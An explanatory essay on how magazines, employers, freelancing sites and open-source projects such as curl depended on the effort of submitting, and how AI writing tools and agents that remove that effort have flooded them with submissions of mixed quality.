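# Human institutions that depend on effort, and what happens when AI agents remove it

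## How effort keeps an institution working

Many institutions accept submissions from anyone. Employers read job applications, government agencies read comments on proposed rules, shops handle refund requests, and volunteers who run free software projects review code from people they have never met. Hardly any of them could cope if everyone entitled to submit something did so. They manage because submitting takes time and effort, and most people have other things to do. Since late 2022, programs that generate text have removed much of that effort, and AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as browsing, writing and filing, on someone's behalf) are removing much of the rest.

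The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* ran into the problem early. Its editor, Neil Clarke, considers stories from anyone, and Marketplace reported that the magazine typically paid 12 cents a word in 2023. It normally received about 1,100 submissions a month, according to Quartz. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Clarke's team noticed about 50 stories that looked machine-written. In January they noticed twice as many. By noon on 20 February, the magazine had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, Clarke said in NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023). He stopped accepting submissions that day.

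Clarke has never explained how he recognises a generated story, so these counts rest on his judgement. His account of the motive is easier to check, because people had the same motive before ChatGPT. In *A Concerning Trend* (2023), Clarke described a trickle of plagiarised stories going back to the start of the pandemic, from people who wanted the fee and did not want to write. He called it a minor nuisance. Then ChatGPT made it easier for such people to produce a story, and websites and video channels about making money online began to recommend it together with lists of magazines that paid, one of which included *Clarkesworld*.

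The magazine reopened in March 2023 and is still going. Liptak (2026), in *How Clarkesworld Magazine has endured for two decades*, counted 241 issues at its twentieth anniversary. Clarke (2026), in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, reported 14,805 submissions for 2025, excluding those that ended in a ban. That was about 130 more a month than in 2024, and the number of stories he suspected but wasn't sure about also rose by about 130 a month. Software he wrote now moves suspicious stories into a separate queue, which he alone reads. In an earlier post, Clarke called this a "pressure valve" and said it saves him no time. It keeps suspicious stories away from his other readers but gives him substantial extra work, which he accepts because he wants unknown writers to have a way in.

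### When it pays to file

Friction is the time, skill, money or bother that an action requires of the person who takes it. Submission friction is what it takes to file a report, claim, comment, review or application, and review friction is what it takes to read, check and answer one. Either can change without the other. A chatbot cut the time needed to produce a short story from days or weeks to minutes, but Clarke still had to open each one.

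Let p be the chance that a submission succeeds, b the benefit to the sender if it does, and c the submission cost. A person who cares only about the payoff files when

p × b > c

Formal models of academic publishing use the same rule. In *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), for instance, a would-be author submits a paper if the expected value of reaching a human reviewer outweighs the effort of producing the paper.

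Suppose a company pays $500 for each genuine fault that a stranger reports in its software, and a particular report has a 2% chance of being genuine. On average, the report is worth $10 to its sender. If writing it takes eight hours and the sender values an hour at $20, the report costs $160 to submit and isn't worth submitting. If an agent writes it and the sender spends five minutes, the cost falls to $1.67, assuming the agent costs almost nothing to run. The sender now gains $8.33 on average by filing the report, and has the same incentive to file more.

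A report that takes eight hours is worth sending only if its chance of success is at least 160/500, or 32%. For one that takes five minutes, the break-even chance is 1 in 300. Reports with a chance between those figures used to go unsent.

Suppose each report takes two hours to check. When senders needed a 32% chance of being right, the company spent at most about six hours checking for every genuine fault. If reports have a 2% chance, it has to check fifty to find one fault, which takes a hundred hours. At $20 an hour that costs $2,000, and the company also owes the $500 reward, so the scheme is only worthwhile if a fault is worth more than $2,500 to it. The fifty senders together spend about four hours. Each gains $8.33 on average and causes the company $40 of checking, which the sender has no reason to take into account.

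The company can check less carefully. According to *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026), if researchers produce k times as many plausible manuscripts for scientific journals and reviewers have no more time than before, the time for each manuscript falls to roughly 1/k of what it was. But careless checking presumably changes p. A hurried reader accepts more bad work and rejects more good work, and both errors favour people who send a lot of bad work. Faster checking may not help either. In the model of *Certification under Cheap Generation*, AI tools for reviewers shorten the wait only if the capacity they add, plus the work they save by screening out or deterring weak papers, exceeds the human work that extra submissions create.

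Some evidence suggests that journals are worse off now that manuscripts take less effort to write. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) cites a study by Gartenberg and colleagues, which found that submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by 42% after ChatGPT appeared. Manuscripts with a lot of AI-generated text accounted for most of the rise, and editors were much more likely to reject them without sending them to reviewers.

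Real people do not know p, and they do not weigh c dispassionately. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* also cites a survey that asked authors at a large computer science conference to estimate their papers' chances of acceptance. The median estimate was 70%, but the conference accepted about 25%. Senders decide whether to file based on the chance they think they have, and they seem to be optimistic about it.

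With c the error goes the other way. The blogger Scott Alexander collected examples in *Beware Trivial Inconveniences* (2009). In one, a shop sells an $800 television with a $200 rebate, knowing that many buyers will never fill in the form. By the condition above, nearly all of them should, since p is close to 1 and the form takes less than $200 worth of time. Another example, closer to *Clarkesworld*, is the blog Overcoming Bias, which invited readers to email a moderator if they had something to publish. Very few ever did. When the forum Less Wrong let people post directly, several dozen soon did. Alexander adds that emailing a moderator felt presumptuous, which also discourages people. These are anecdotes, and Alexander says he knows of no theory that unifies them, but they suggest that removing a small hassle can increase activity far more than the time saved would lead one to expect.

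Both corrections help explain the magazine's flood. A 5,000-word story at 12 cents a word earns $600. In 2025 only 1.21% of submissions reached the second round of reading, so an average story was worth at most about $7 to somebody who wanted only the money. At $20 an hour, that pays for 22 minutes of work. People who wrote stories by hand must have had other reasons, and those who wanted only the money mostly stayed away. They began submitting once a story took five minutes, because someone online had told them it was easy money, although the true p for their stories was close to zero. Clarke asked other editors and found that the flood was worst at magazines with higher pay and no closing dates, where b is high and c is low.

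### Four jobs that friction does

*Levels of Friction* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2025) ranks activities on a scale from 0 to 6. Level 0 covers things that happen by default, level 1 things that are legal and easy, and level 2 things that are available but annoying. Higher levels include crimes, and level 6 is the physically impossible. According to Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, current AI moves many tasks from level 2 to level 1 or 0. Mowshowitz thinks most friction is waste and would be glad to see an AI handle it, and sees a problem only where friction is "load bearing", meaning that an arrangement depends on it without anyone having said so. In institutions that take submissions, friction can do four different jobs.

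Effort limits the volume of submissions. An editor who can read 1,100 stories a month never has to announce a cap if about 1,100 arrive. For this purpose, how many people the effort deters matters much more than who they are.

Effort separates serious senders from unserious ones. The same amount of effort can do this well or badly, depending on whom it deters most.

Effort makes abuse unprofitable. Mowshowitz gives the example of a customer service desk, where asking for a refund is annoying enough that the shop can mostly assume the request is honest and save the cost of reviewing it. If asking becomes effortless, the shop has to start checking requests, including those from honest customers.

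Effort also keeps most people from claiming what they could. The television rebate is a genuine offer, but the seller has set its prices expecting that most buyers won't send in the form. If one buyer in four claims the $200 rebate, the $800 television sells for $750 on average. If every buyer has an agent that claims it, the television sells for $600, and the seller will presumably raise the price or drop the rebate. Little of value seems lost when customers collect what a shop promised them. But the form may also deter people with forged receipts, so the same effort can both prevent fraud and keep honest customers from collecting their money.

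### Signals and ordeals

The sorting job has the most theory behind it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) asks how an employer who cannot see ability before hiring can learn anything from an applicant's education. Spence argues that education is informative only if it costs able people less than it costs others. Cost here includes time and what Spence calls psychic costs. If education costs everyone the same, everyone makes the same choice about it, and the employer cannot tell them apart. A costly signal is an action that conveys information about a quality because it costs more for people who lack that quality.

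In Spence's numerical example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. An amount y of education costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2, and it makes nobody better at the job. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive group stays below y\* if 2 − y\* < 1, and the more productive group reaches it if 2 − y\*/2 > 1. So any y\* between 1 and 2 separates the two groups perfectly.

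Suppose a machine does nine tenths of the work for everyone in Spence's model. With the bar at 1.5, the cost of clearing it falls from 1.5 to 0.15 for the less productive group and from 0.75 to 0.075 for the more productive group. Both groups clear it, so the employer can't tell them apart. The employer could restore the sorting by raising the bar to between 10 and 20, but applicants would then waste as much effort as before. If the machine makes the cost of clearing the bar the same for both groups, no bar works, because that cost would have to be above 1 to keep the less productive out and below 1 to let the more productive in. Which case applies is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between institutions. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) raises the possibility that the visible features editors use for a first look at a manuscript are becoming less informative about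 its quality.

Losing a signal does not always hurt the people who were sending it. If the two groups are the same size and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With the bar at 1.5, the less productive get 1, and the more productive get 2 but spend 0.75 to clear it, which leaves them 1.25. Both groups are better off without the bar. This result assumes that the employer uses the information only to set wages. An employer with one post and a thousand applicants can also use it to decide whom to hire.

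Economists use "ordeal" to mean a burden that has no use of its own but that people must bear to get a benefit. Eyal and Herlitz give long waits, travel and form-filling for healthcare as examples. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) notes that other researchers study much the same thing as "sludge" or "red tape". The classic defence of ordeals comes from Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*. If one applicant would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a transfer and another would gain 10, a burden of 11 units keeps the second applicant away and still leaves the first 89 ahead. The ordeal separates the two because they would benefit by different amounts, so it works even if the form is equally tedious for both. It works better still if it weighs more heavily on people who do not need the help. If an AI agent fills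 in the form and the burden drops from 11 units to 1, both apply.

Even a tiny burden can sort people when they expect different chances of success. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013) fitted a model to a field experiment with a cash-transfer programme in Indonesia. Most of the sorting in the model came from richer households that expected to fail the asset test and so did not apply if applying cost anything. In the filing condition, these households have a very small p, and the cost no longer deters them when c reaches zero.

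### Where the new submissions come from

In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) treat *Clarkesworld* as one example of a general problem. They write that many systems relied on the difficulty of writing and thinking to limit how much they received, and that the people handling it can no longer keep up. Their examples include newspapers' letters pages, academic journals, legislators' offices, courts and employers. The essay doesn't measure the problem in any of these places. For the courts, *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* cites work by Shah and Levy that suggests AI use is behind a "dramatic increase" in cases before US federal courts.

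When submissions increase, the extra ones can be of three kinds. Some are fraudulent, with the sender lying about who they are, what happened or who wrote the text. Some are low-effort work from honest people who haven't checked whether what they are sending is any good. Others come from people with a good case whom the effort used to put off. Schneier and Sanders firmly support this last group, because they think it is good if AI tools now give everyone the writing help that rich people and large organisations have always been able to buy. They object when the same tools let a lobbyist pass off one opinion as hundreds.

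The earlier example of the software company shows why friction puts this last group at a disadvantage. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of having found a real fault but writes English slowly and would need twenty hours to produce an acceptable report. The expected reward is $300 and the cost is $400, so this person stays silent, while a fluent writer with a 35% chance of being right submits a report. The eight-hour report therefore selected for people who found reports easy to write, as well as for good reports. When an agent cuts the twenty hours to five minutes, the company receives one more report that takes two hours to check and is worth checking.

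Recipients find the three hard to tell apart, and rules against one tend to exclude another. *Clarkesworld* refuses stories that authors have written, developed or translated with AI tools, and asks every author to declare that they used none. The rule bars fraudulent submissions, in which the sender makes that declaration about a generated story, but it also bars writers who use a model to translate their own stories from another language. Clarke worried in 2023 that defences against the flood of generated submissions would raise barriers for new and international authors, whom short fiction needs. The magazine had also been opening short submission windows for stories in languages other than English, with very good results, but Clarke wrote in January 2026 that these were on hold because dealing with AI had taken up so much time.

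## Job applications: what a cover letter told employers when it took effort

An employer who advertises a job has much the same problem as Clarke, and a letter tailored to the job used to help. To write one, an applicant had to read the advertisement, work out what the employer needed and say something relevant about it. This is easier for people who know the work, and people who particularly want the job have more reason to do it. Most others sent the same letter everywhere. Employers could therefore learn something from the effort behind a tailored letter, much as Spence's employers learned from education.

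### A freelancing site before and after ChatGPT

On Freelancer.com, people post one-off tasks such as building a website, and freelancers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. The site's records include each proposal, who got the job, how the job went, and when each applicant first opened the advertisement. Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time from then until the application. Before ChatGPT's release, this time averaged about a minute and a half.

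To measure tailoring, the researchers had a language model compare each proposal with its advertisement and answer nine questions, scoring each 0, 1 or 2. Five questions concern the particular job, such as whether the applicant had read the details and understood the goal. These count double, but score nothing if the applicant had sent an almost identical proposal elsewhere. The other four concern relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. The total runs from 0 to 18. When people also graded a small sample, the model's scores differed from theirs no more than their scores differed from each other.

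Before ChatGPT, employers clearly valued tailoring. With price, reputation, country and time of arrival held constant, a score one standard deviation higher improved a proposal's chance of winning as much as a $25.67 price cut, when the average price was about $149. Employers responded to the five job-specific questions and showed no clear response to the other four. The same worker scored higher on proposals they spent longer on. Workers who had spent longer on their application were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, so even a minute or two of attention apparently helped predict how someone would work.

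In April 2023 the site introduced its own AI tool, which wrote a proposal at the click of a button for members on certain paid plans. The average score rose from 5.16 before ChatGPT to 7.50 in the last four months of the data. Proposals written with the tool averaged 11.88. The value of a one-standard-deviation improvement fell to $14.85, and a high score no longer predicted a five-star job. Time spent on a proposal still predicted one, but employers can't see it, and among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower. Scores varied more than before, but employers had less reason to care about the differences.

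*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the launch of the same tool by comparing workers whose plans included it with workers whose plans did not. It measured tailoring by how much a letter's words overlapped with those of the advertisement. Access to the tool made letters more tailored, especially for workers whose earlier letters had been generic. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and getting a private message from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers could not tell which were which, so freelancers who still wrote every proposal by hand lost much of the benefit of tailoring. Employers relied more on workers' past record on the site, which presumably makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

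### What the simulation adds

The results so far come from the site's records, which don't show whether employers ended up with worse workers, because nobody observes ability directly. To estimate that, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT in which more able workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal. They inferred each worker's ability and cost of doing the job from the price and effort the worker chose. Then they simulated the same market with proposals that carry no information, so employers had to rely on price, reputation and other visible characteristics.

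In the simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This is partly because employers can no longer tell who is good, and partly because abler workers tend to have higher costs, which puts them at a disadvantage when price matters more. Wages fall by 5%. Workers as a group are 4% worse off, even though they no longer spend time writing cover letters. Employers gain slightly because lower wages more than make up for weaker hires.

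In 2024, employers on Freelancer.com still put more than half the old dollar value on tailoring, so letters had not become worthless, as the simulation assumes. The simulation also leaves out AI's other effects, such as how well a weak coder can now do the job. After ChatGPT, the share of posted jobs that led to a hire was only 3% lower, and Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages in the five months after the tool's launch. This doesn't contradict the simulation, since different people can get the work while the totals stay the same. But the 19% is an estimate of what would happen if letters became worthless and nothing else changed, not an observed result.

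### When weak and strong applicants send the same letter

Galdin and Silbert's simulation assumes that letters become uninformative. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, examines when that would happen. The model has strong and weak applicants, an employer who wants to judge them correctly, and a company that sells AI writing help for a membership fee plus a usage fee. The employer can't see which applicants used the AI. Economists call the outcome "separation" when strong and weak applicants send different letters, so the employer can tell them apart, and "pooling" when they send the same letter, so the employer has to judge everyone as average.

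In Vaccari's model, AI can make strong applicants' cost advantage fall and then recover, because weak applicants save more effort by using AI and so find it worth paying for sooner.

Suppose each unit of quality in a handwritten letter takes a weak applicant $4 worth of effort and a strong one $3 worth. A tool with a flat $6 fee cuts this to $1 for the weak applicant and 50 cents for the strong one, who needs less time to correct the output. Weak applicants start using the tool at quality 2 and strong applicants at quality 2.4, the points where the effort saved covers the fee.

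| Quality of letter | Cost to a weak applicant | Cost to a strong applicant | Strong applicant's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 | $3.00 | $1.00 |
| 2 | $8.00 | $6.00 | $2.00 |
| 2.4 | $8.40 | $7.20 | $1.20 |
| 4 | $10.00 | $8.00 | $2.00 |
| 6 | $12.00 | $9.00 | $3.00 |

Between quality 2 and 2.4, the weak applicant improves the letter with the tool while the strong applicant still works by hand. Above 2.4, both use the tool and the strong applicant's advantage grows again, but it does not return to $2 until quality 4.

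Now suppose that being judged strong instead of weak is worth $12, and that 90% of applicants are strong. If everyone sends a letter of quality 2, the employer judges them all as average, which is worth $10.80. After the cost of the letter, weak applicants are $2.80 ahead and strong ones $4.80. A strong applicant who sends a slightly better letter gets no credit, because the improvement would have been cheaper for a weak applicant. To be recognised as strong, they would need a letter better than quality 4, which would cost them more than $8 and leave less than $4. Nobody gains by changing their letter, so pooling continues.

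Applicants no longer all send the same letter if only half of them are strong. The shared letter is then worth $6, and weak applicants won't pay $8 for it. They send the bare minimum, and strong applicants send a letter of quality 6, since a weak applicant would gain by copying anything less. Without AI, quality 3 would have been enough. Either letter costs the strong applicant $9, so AI doubles the letter's quality without lowering its cost. With other numbers, some weak applicants match the strong ones' letter and the rest don't try to. Vaccari calls this partial pooling.

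Employers can also still tell strong applicants from weak ones if the tool has no membership fee, because the strong applicants' advantage then never dips. Vaccari finds that competing companies offering the same finished tool would drop the fee. Employers can also keep telling applicants apart by asking for evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial, if they can run enough trials.

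Freelancer.com's tool came with an $8.95-a-month membership and had no charge per use, and that kind of pricing can produce the dip. But in the model weak applicants take up AI first, whereas Cui and colleagues found that members who used the tool had previously written letters about as tailored as those of members who didn't. People may have bought the membership mainly because it let them send more applications. Theory doesn't settle the direction of the effect either, since *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) presents a model in which giving applicants AI can increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes.

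### More applications for each job

The average job on Freelancer.com drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 after it. Judging by their clicks, employers looked at about 17 of them, up from 12. An application's chance of winning fell by more than half.

Other labour markets have also seen large increases, though it is harder to tell how much AI contributed. *The application explosion* (Tyler, 2026) reports that British employers now receive an average of 140 applications per graduate vacancy. The Institute of Student Employers, where Tyler works, put the figure at 38 in 2002/3, and it had already more than doubled by 2022/3, when AI writing tools had barely arrived. Graduate recruitment also fell by 8% at 155 large companies, according to Times Higher Education's *Large employers hire more apprentices as graduate jobs cut back* (2025). A fall of that size would raise applications per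 vacancy by about 9% even if the number of applications stayed the same.

The figures from LinkedIn, which sells recruitment services, have the same weakness. Fortune (2025) reported that applications through the site had risen by more than 45% in a year, partly because of AI tools. *‘It feels challenging to break through’* (Munis, 2026) describes a LinkedIn survey in which two-thirds of recruiters said that qualified people had become harder to find, although the number of applicants per open role had doubled since spring 2022. We would expect this if letters had become less informative, but recruiters might say the same for other reasons.

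Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect platforms to respond to mass applications, and to other things agents can send in bulk, with charges or limits.

### Two signals each

Employers hiring academic economists had too many applications long before AI. *The Job Market for New Economists* (Coles, Cawley and colleagues, 2010) reports that candidates applied to an average of 80 employers, because one more application took very little effort. Employers received hundreds of applications and had trouble telling who would take the job. Interviewing even a brilliant candidate is a waste if they are bound to go elsewhere. One recruiting chair admitted that his committee had found enough acceptable people after reading half of the applications, and left several hundred unread.

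Since 2006, the American Economic Association has let each job candidate send a signal of special interest to at most two employers. Sending one takes hardly any effort, but employers can believe it because a candidate who signals to one employer gives up the chance to signal to another. An AI agent could write eighty cover letters in an evening, each professing a particular interest in the department, but the candidate would still have only two signals to send.

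Signals can help even if candidates send them at random. Coles and colleagues imagine two firms with one interview each and two equally good workers. If the firms choose at random, they pick the same worker half the time, and the other gets no interview. If each worker first signals to one firm at random, then half the time each firm receives one signal and interviews the worker who sent it. Otherwise one firm receives both signals, and the firms still pick the same worker half the time. Signaling therefore lowers the overall chance that they pick the same worker from one half to one quarter.

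To estimate the real effect, the association asked candidates where they would have sent a third signal. Economics departments that received a signal interviewed the candidate 31.5% of the time, compared with 24.7% for departments that candidates named but did not signal. This wasn't a randomised experiment, and a third choice may be a worse match than the first two. But the difference was about 21 percentage points at liberal arts colleges, which often worry that applicants would rather be at a research university. At other departments it was about 3 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This fits the idea that signals matter most to employers who doubt a candidate's interest. The scheme is still in use with the same limit, and the AEA's *Signaling for Interviews in the Economics Job Market* gives 3 December 2026 as the date for sending this season's signals to employers.

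A signal that applicants can send a limited number of times replaces only part of what a tailored letter did. It shows interest, but employers on Freelancer.com mostly wanted to know who would do the job well. The limit also has to be tight to work. Freelancer.com already limits free members to 6 applications a month and those paying $8.95 to 100, yet the number of applications per job doubled.

### The well coached

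Perhaps letters were never a fair test, since an applicant with a good careers adviser, or a parent in the profession, could always send a better one. Evidence from economics gives this objection some support. Coles and colleagues note that informal expressions of interest often depended on the reputation and dedication of a candidate's adviser, whereas every candidate gets the same two signals of interest, and those from highly ranked and lower-ranked departments used them at almost the same rate. AI might also reduce these advantages. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved the letters of weaker applicants most, but this brought them no more interviews because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that mattered less to recruiters.

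The objection is much weaker on Freelancer.com. Employers there showed no clear preference for polished English, and the same worker's proposals were more tailored when the worker spent longer on them. Coaching can't explain that difference. Employers' substitute for the letter is a worker's past record on the site, which newcomers don't have. But these proposals typically took less than two minutes to write. An applicant might spend a weekend on a letter to a law firm and show it to several people, which leaves far more room for coaching, so losing the signal there may be easier to defend.

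## Open-source projects: bug reports and code from strangers

Anyone may use, copy and change open-source software, and most projects also let anyone propose improvements. On GitHub, the website where much of this work happens, a stranger who has fixed a fault or added a feature opens a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, reviews it and decides whether to merge it into the version everyone uses. People who find a fault but have no fix can report it. Maintainers usually want security flaws reported privately, so that they can publish a fix before attackers learn of them.

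Reviewing strangers' work takes time that open-source projects barely have. Daniel Stenberg runs the project behind curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. He told a conference in February 2026 that the typical project has a single maintainer (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

It made sense for projects to welcome strangers while contributing took effort. Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a program for searching and combining large amounts of data. Lamb (2026) writes in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that anyone who had learned the project, its programming language and its procedures had shown commitment, and that the project owed them a review. The effort also limited the number of contributions and favoured people who used the software, since they already understood part of it. Most contributions were worth accepting. Before AI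 coding tools existed, maintainers of 291 projects merged about 85% of 166,884 pull requests, according to an earlier study that Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) use for comparison in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*.

### curl's bug bounty

Phones, cars and games consoles contain curl. Stenberg estimates that 30 billion copies are in use, so a security flaw in it could do great harm. In April 2019 the project started a bug bounty, which paid strangers to find such flaws. HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for many organisations, collected the reports. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the bounty had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost just over $100,000 by the time it ended, which works out at about $1,150 per vulnerability.

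For most of that time, people put a lot of work into finding something to report, and about one report in six described a real vulnerability. Then chatbots made it easy to produce a report without finding anything. By early 2026 Stenberg put the figure at one in 20 or 30. At one in 25, a report was still worth about $46 to its sender on average, which is plenty for a few minutes' work. That average combines skilled researchers, who had much better odds, with people who sent whatever a chatbot gave them. Many of the people relying on chatbots were apparently sincere. Stenberg thinks they believed ChatGPT would find a security flaw if they asked it to.

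One report from May 2025 described an attack on curl through HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. It included a demonstration and output from a debugging tool, but the output was fake, and the supposedly flawed function did not exist in curl. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on the report.

Stenberg tried several ways to stop such reports. He added a question to the form asking whether reporters had used AI. Three or four admitted it, and then people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. He exposed bad reports in public, which helped a little. It's FOSS (2026) quotes him defending ridicule as one of the better ways to teach people never to report a flaw they don't understand and can't reproduce. These measures added very little effort or risk to sending a bad report. Lying on a form takes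 no effort, opening a new account takes minutes, and shame has less effect on people who use pseudonyms, as many of curl's reporters do.

The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026. In a notice that appears in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it explained that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to invent problems in bad faith. But on 4 February Stenberg wrote that ending the rewards might not make much difference. Four days is a very short trial. Still, a member of his conference audience said that reports to another project had risen by 600% although it had never paid for any. (A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested keeping the rewards and charging a small deposit for each report.)

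Reporters can gain credit as well as money. Confirmed vulnerabilities go into a public catalogue called CVE, and the entry traditionally credits whoever reported the flaw. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, suspects that many people now send AI-generated reports and pull requests for this kind of credit, because recruiters look at it. Neil maintains an open-source project and can only guess at people's motives, but a desire for credit would explain why projects that pay no bounty had the same trouble.

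### Better reports, and more of them

After the bounty ended, curl tried taking security reports through GitHub, found it unsuitable, and went back to HackerOne in March 2026. From then on the reports were much better. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that AI slop was no longer a problem. Almost every report still showed signs of AI, but 15–16% described a real vulnerability, about the same share as before AI. More of the others described an ordinary bug worth fixing.

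The end of the rewards may have helped, but maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they had seen the same change. They were answering an informal question on social media, not a survey, but it is very unlikely that all of them had just closed a bounty. Stenberg told etn.se's *New problem* that better tools were the main reason. He had already used AI tools to find more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed.

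The number of reports rose too. In his weekly email of 18 May 2026, Stenberg wrote that curl had received 18 security reports in 24 hours one Thursday that month, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier. In *The pressure* (2026), he wrote that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate.

| Period | Reports a month | Share that were real vulnerabilities | Real vulnerabilities a month |
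|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 9 | 1 in 6 | 1.5 |
| 2025 and early 2026 | about 20 | 1 in 25 | 0.8 |
| Spring 2026 | about 40 | 15–16% | 6 |

A real report takes longer to handle than a false one, which needs no further work once somebody has shown that it is false. If the flaw is real, someone has to judge how serious it is, write a fix, work out when the mistake entered the code, write a public advisory, and discuss all of this with the reporter and the rest of the team. So as the number of reports grew, the average time needed to handle each one grew too.

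By May, good security reports from strangers were taking up almost all of Stenberg's working time. He already worked about 50 hours a week, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. In his email of 5 June 2026, he said he had apologised to curl's developers for merging so few of their pull requests, because the security reports had left him no time to review them.

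The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports throughout July. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) writes that the maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing pull requests and improving the documentation. Companies with a paid support contract could still get help during the break, but no new companies signed up. Stenberg would like more of the businesses that use curl to pay for it so that the project could hire more developers, but he doesn't expect this to happen.

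Ignoring the reports for longer would be risky, since attackers can use the same AI tools to look for the same flaws. In October curl released fixes for 22 vulnerabilities at once. A researcher at the AI company Anthropic had used the company's scanning service to find one of them, curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. Many other findings matter much less. Stenberg, in *Scrutinize our assessments*, complains that AI models keep trying odd combinations of settings that no real program would use, and that their users report every small surprise as a vulnerability. If a project dismisses a genuine but trivial vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and get it into the CVE catalogue anyway.

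Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report less serious flaws in public. This lets others help assess and fix them, but it also gives attackers more time to exploit them. The project has also become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability. In November, an Anthropic service that curl had signed up for sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. So 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing, but the service had greatly exaggerated the severity of most of them.

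By then curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as in the nearly seven years it paid people to report them. This makes its users safer, but quality checks can't do much to help a team overloaded with good reports.

### Pull requests that maintainers flag as slop

Maintainers still complain mostly about bad pull requests. RedMonk, a software analyst firm, describes slop as the result of someone pasting a problem from GitHub into ChatGPT and submitting the answer without checking that it works.

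Raskin and colleagues tried to count such pull requests. They searched 10,000 popular, mature and active GitHub projects for pull requests with "slop" or a similar term, such as "AI spam", in the title or a label. Maintainers often rename or label pull requests this way. After removing false matches by hand, the researchers had 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects.

The earliest flagged pull request dates from July 2024. There were 13 in September 2025, 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May 2026, and the number stayed close to that in June and July, when the data end. Of the 1,786 flagged pull requests, 11 (0.6%) were merged. Maintainers closed most of the others quickly, half of them within about six and a half hours. Only 13.9% of authors disclosed at the start that they had used AI, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. The typical flagged pull request was no bigger than a typical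 one from before AI. Both had one commit (a saved set of changes) and changed two files.

The researchers also recorded why maintainers had flagged or closed each pull request, sometimes finding several reasons for one. They found no reason for 439, the largest group, and two projects accounted for 339 of these. In 141 cases the author had broken the project's rules on AI, in 122 the change made no sense to the maintainer, and in 117 it looked AI-generated. Maintainers called 92 pointless and 76 duplicates of other pull requests. They rejected 64 because the fix was wrong and 42 because the software no longer built or passed its automatic checks. Only someone who knows the project can judge whether a change is pointless, whereas a program can detect a failed build. Lamb also sees a lot of AI-generated code that is correct but solves the wrong problem, or a problem nobody has.

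The low merge rate is weak evidence about AI-assisted code in general, because maintainers had already labelled these pull requests as slop. Some may have come from inexperienced people who used no AI. The trend is also uncertain, because "slop" became a popular word during those months and maintainers may have started applying it to pull requests they used to reject without a label. Two projects account for 42% of the total.

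The count also misses a lot. Lamb's project labels suspicious pull requests "Prolific Author", which the search would not find, and many maintainers presumably close unwanted pull requests without labeling them. Raskin and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound. They also describe a study by Afroz and colleagues that did not depend on labels. In 294 projects, the number of pull requests rose in 2025 and maintainers merged a smaller share of them, especially from people who contributed only once.

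A Linux Foundation survey, funded by the software company Red Hat, suggests that the problem is much more widespread than 76 projects in 10,000. The 234 contributors and maintainers surveyed estimated that about a quarter of incoming pull requests were slop, or close to a third for projects with more than 50 contributors (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). These figures are impressions, and overworked maintainers may well remember the bad pull requests best. Six in ten contributors said they check AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before sending it. Both the estimates and the contributors' accounts could be right, because a few careless people can now send many pull requests.

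Lamb describes this at DataFusion, which had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 in under three hours, and some had opened more than 500 across GitHub. Lamb thinks most of these people mean well, and that someone who types an instruction such as "find and fix bugs in open source projects" sees no harm in it.

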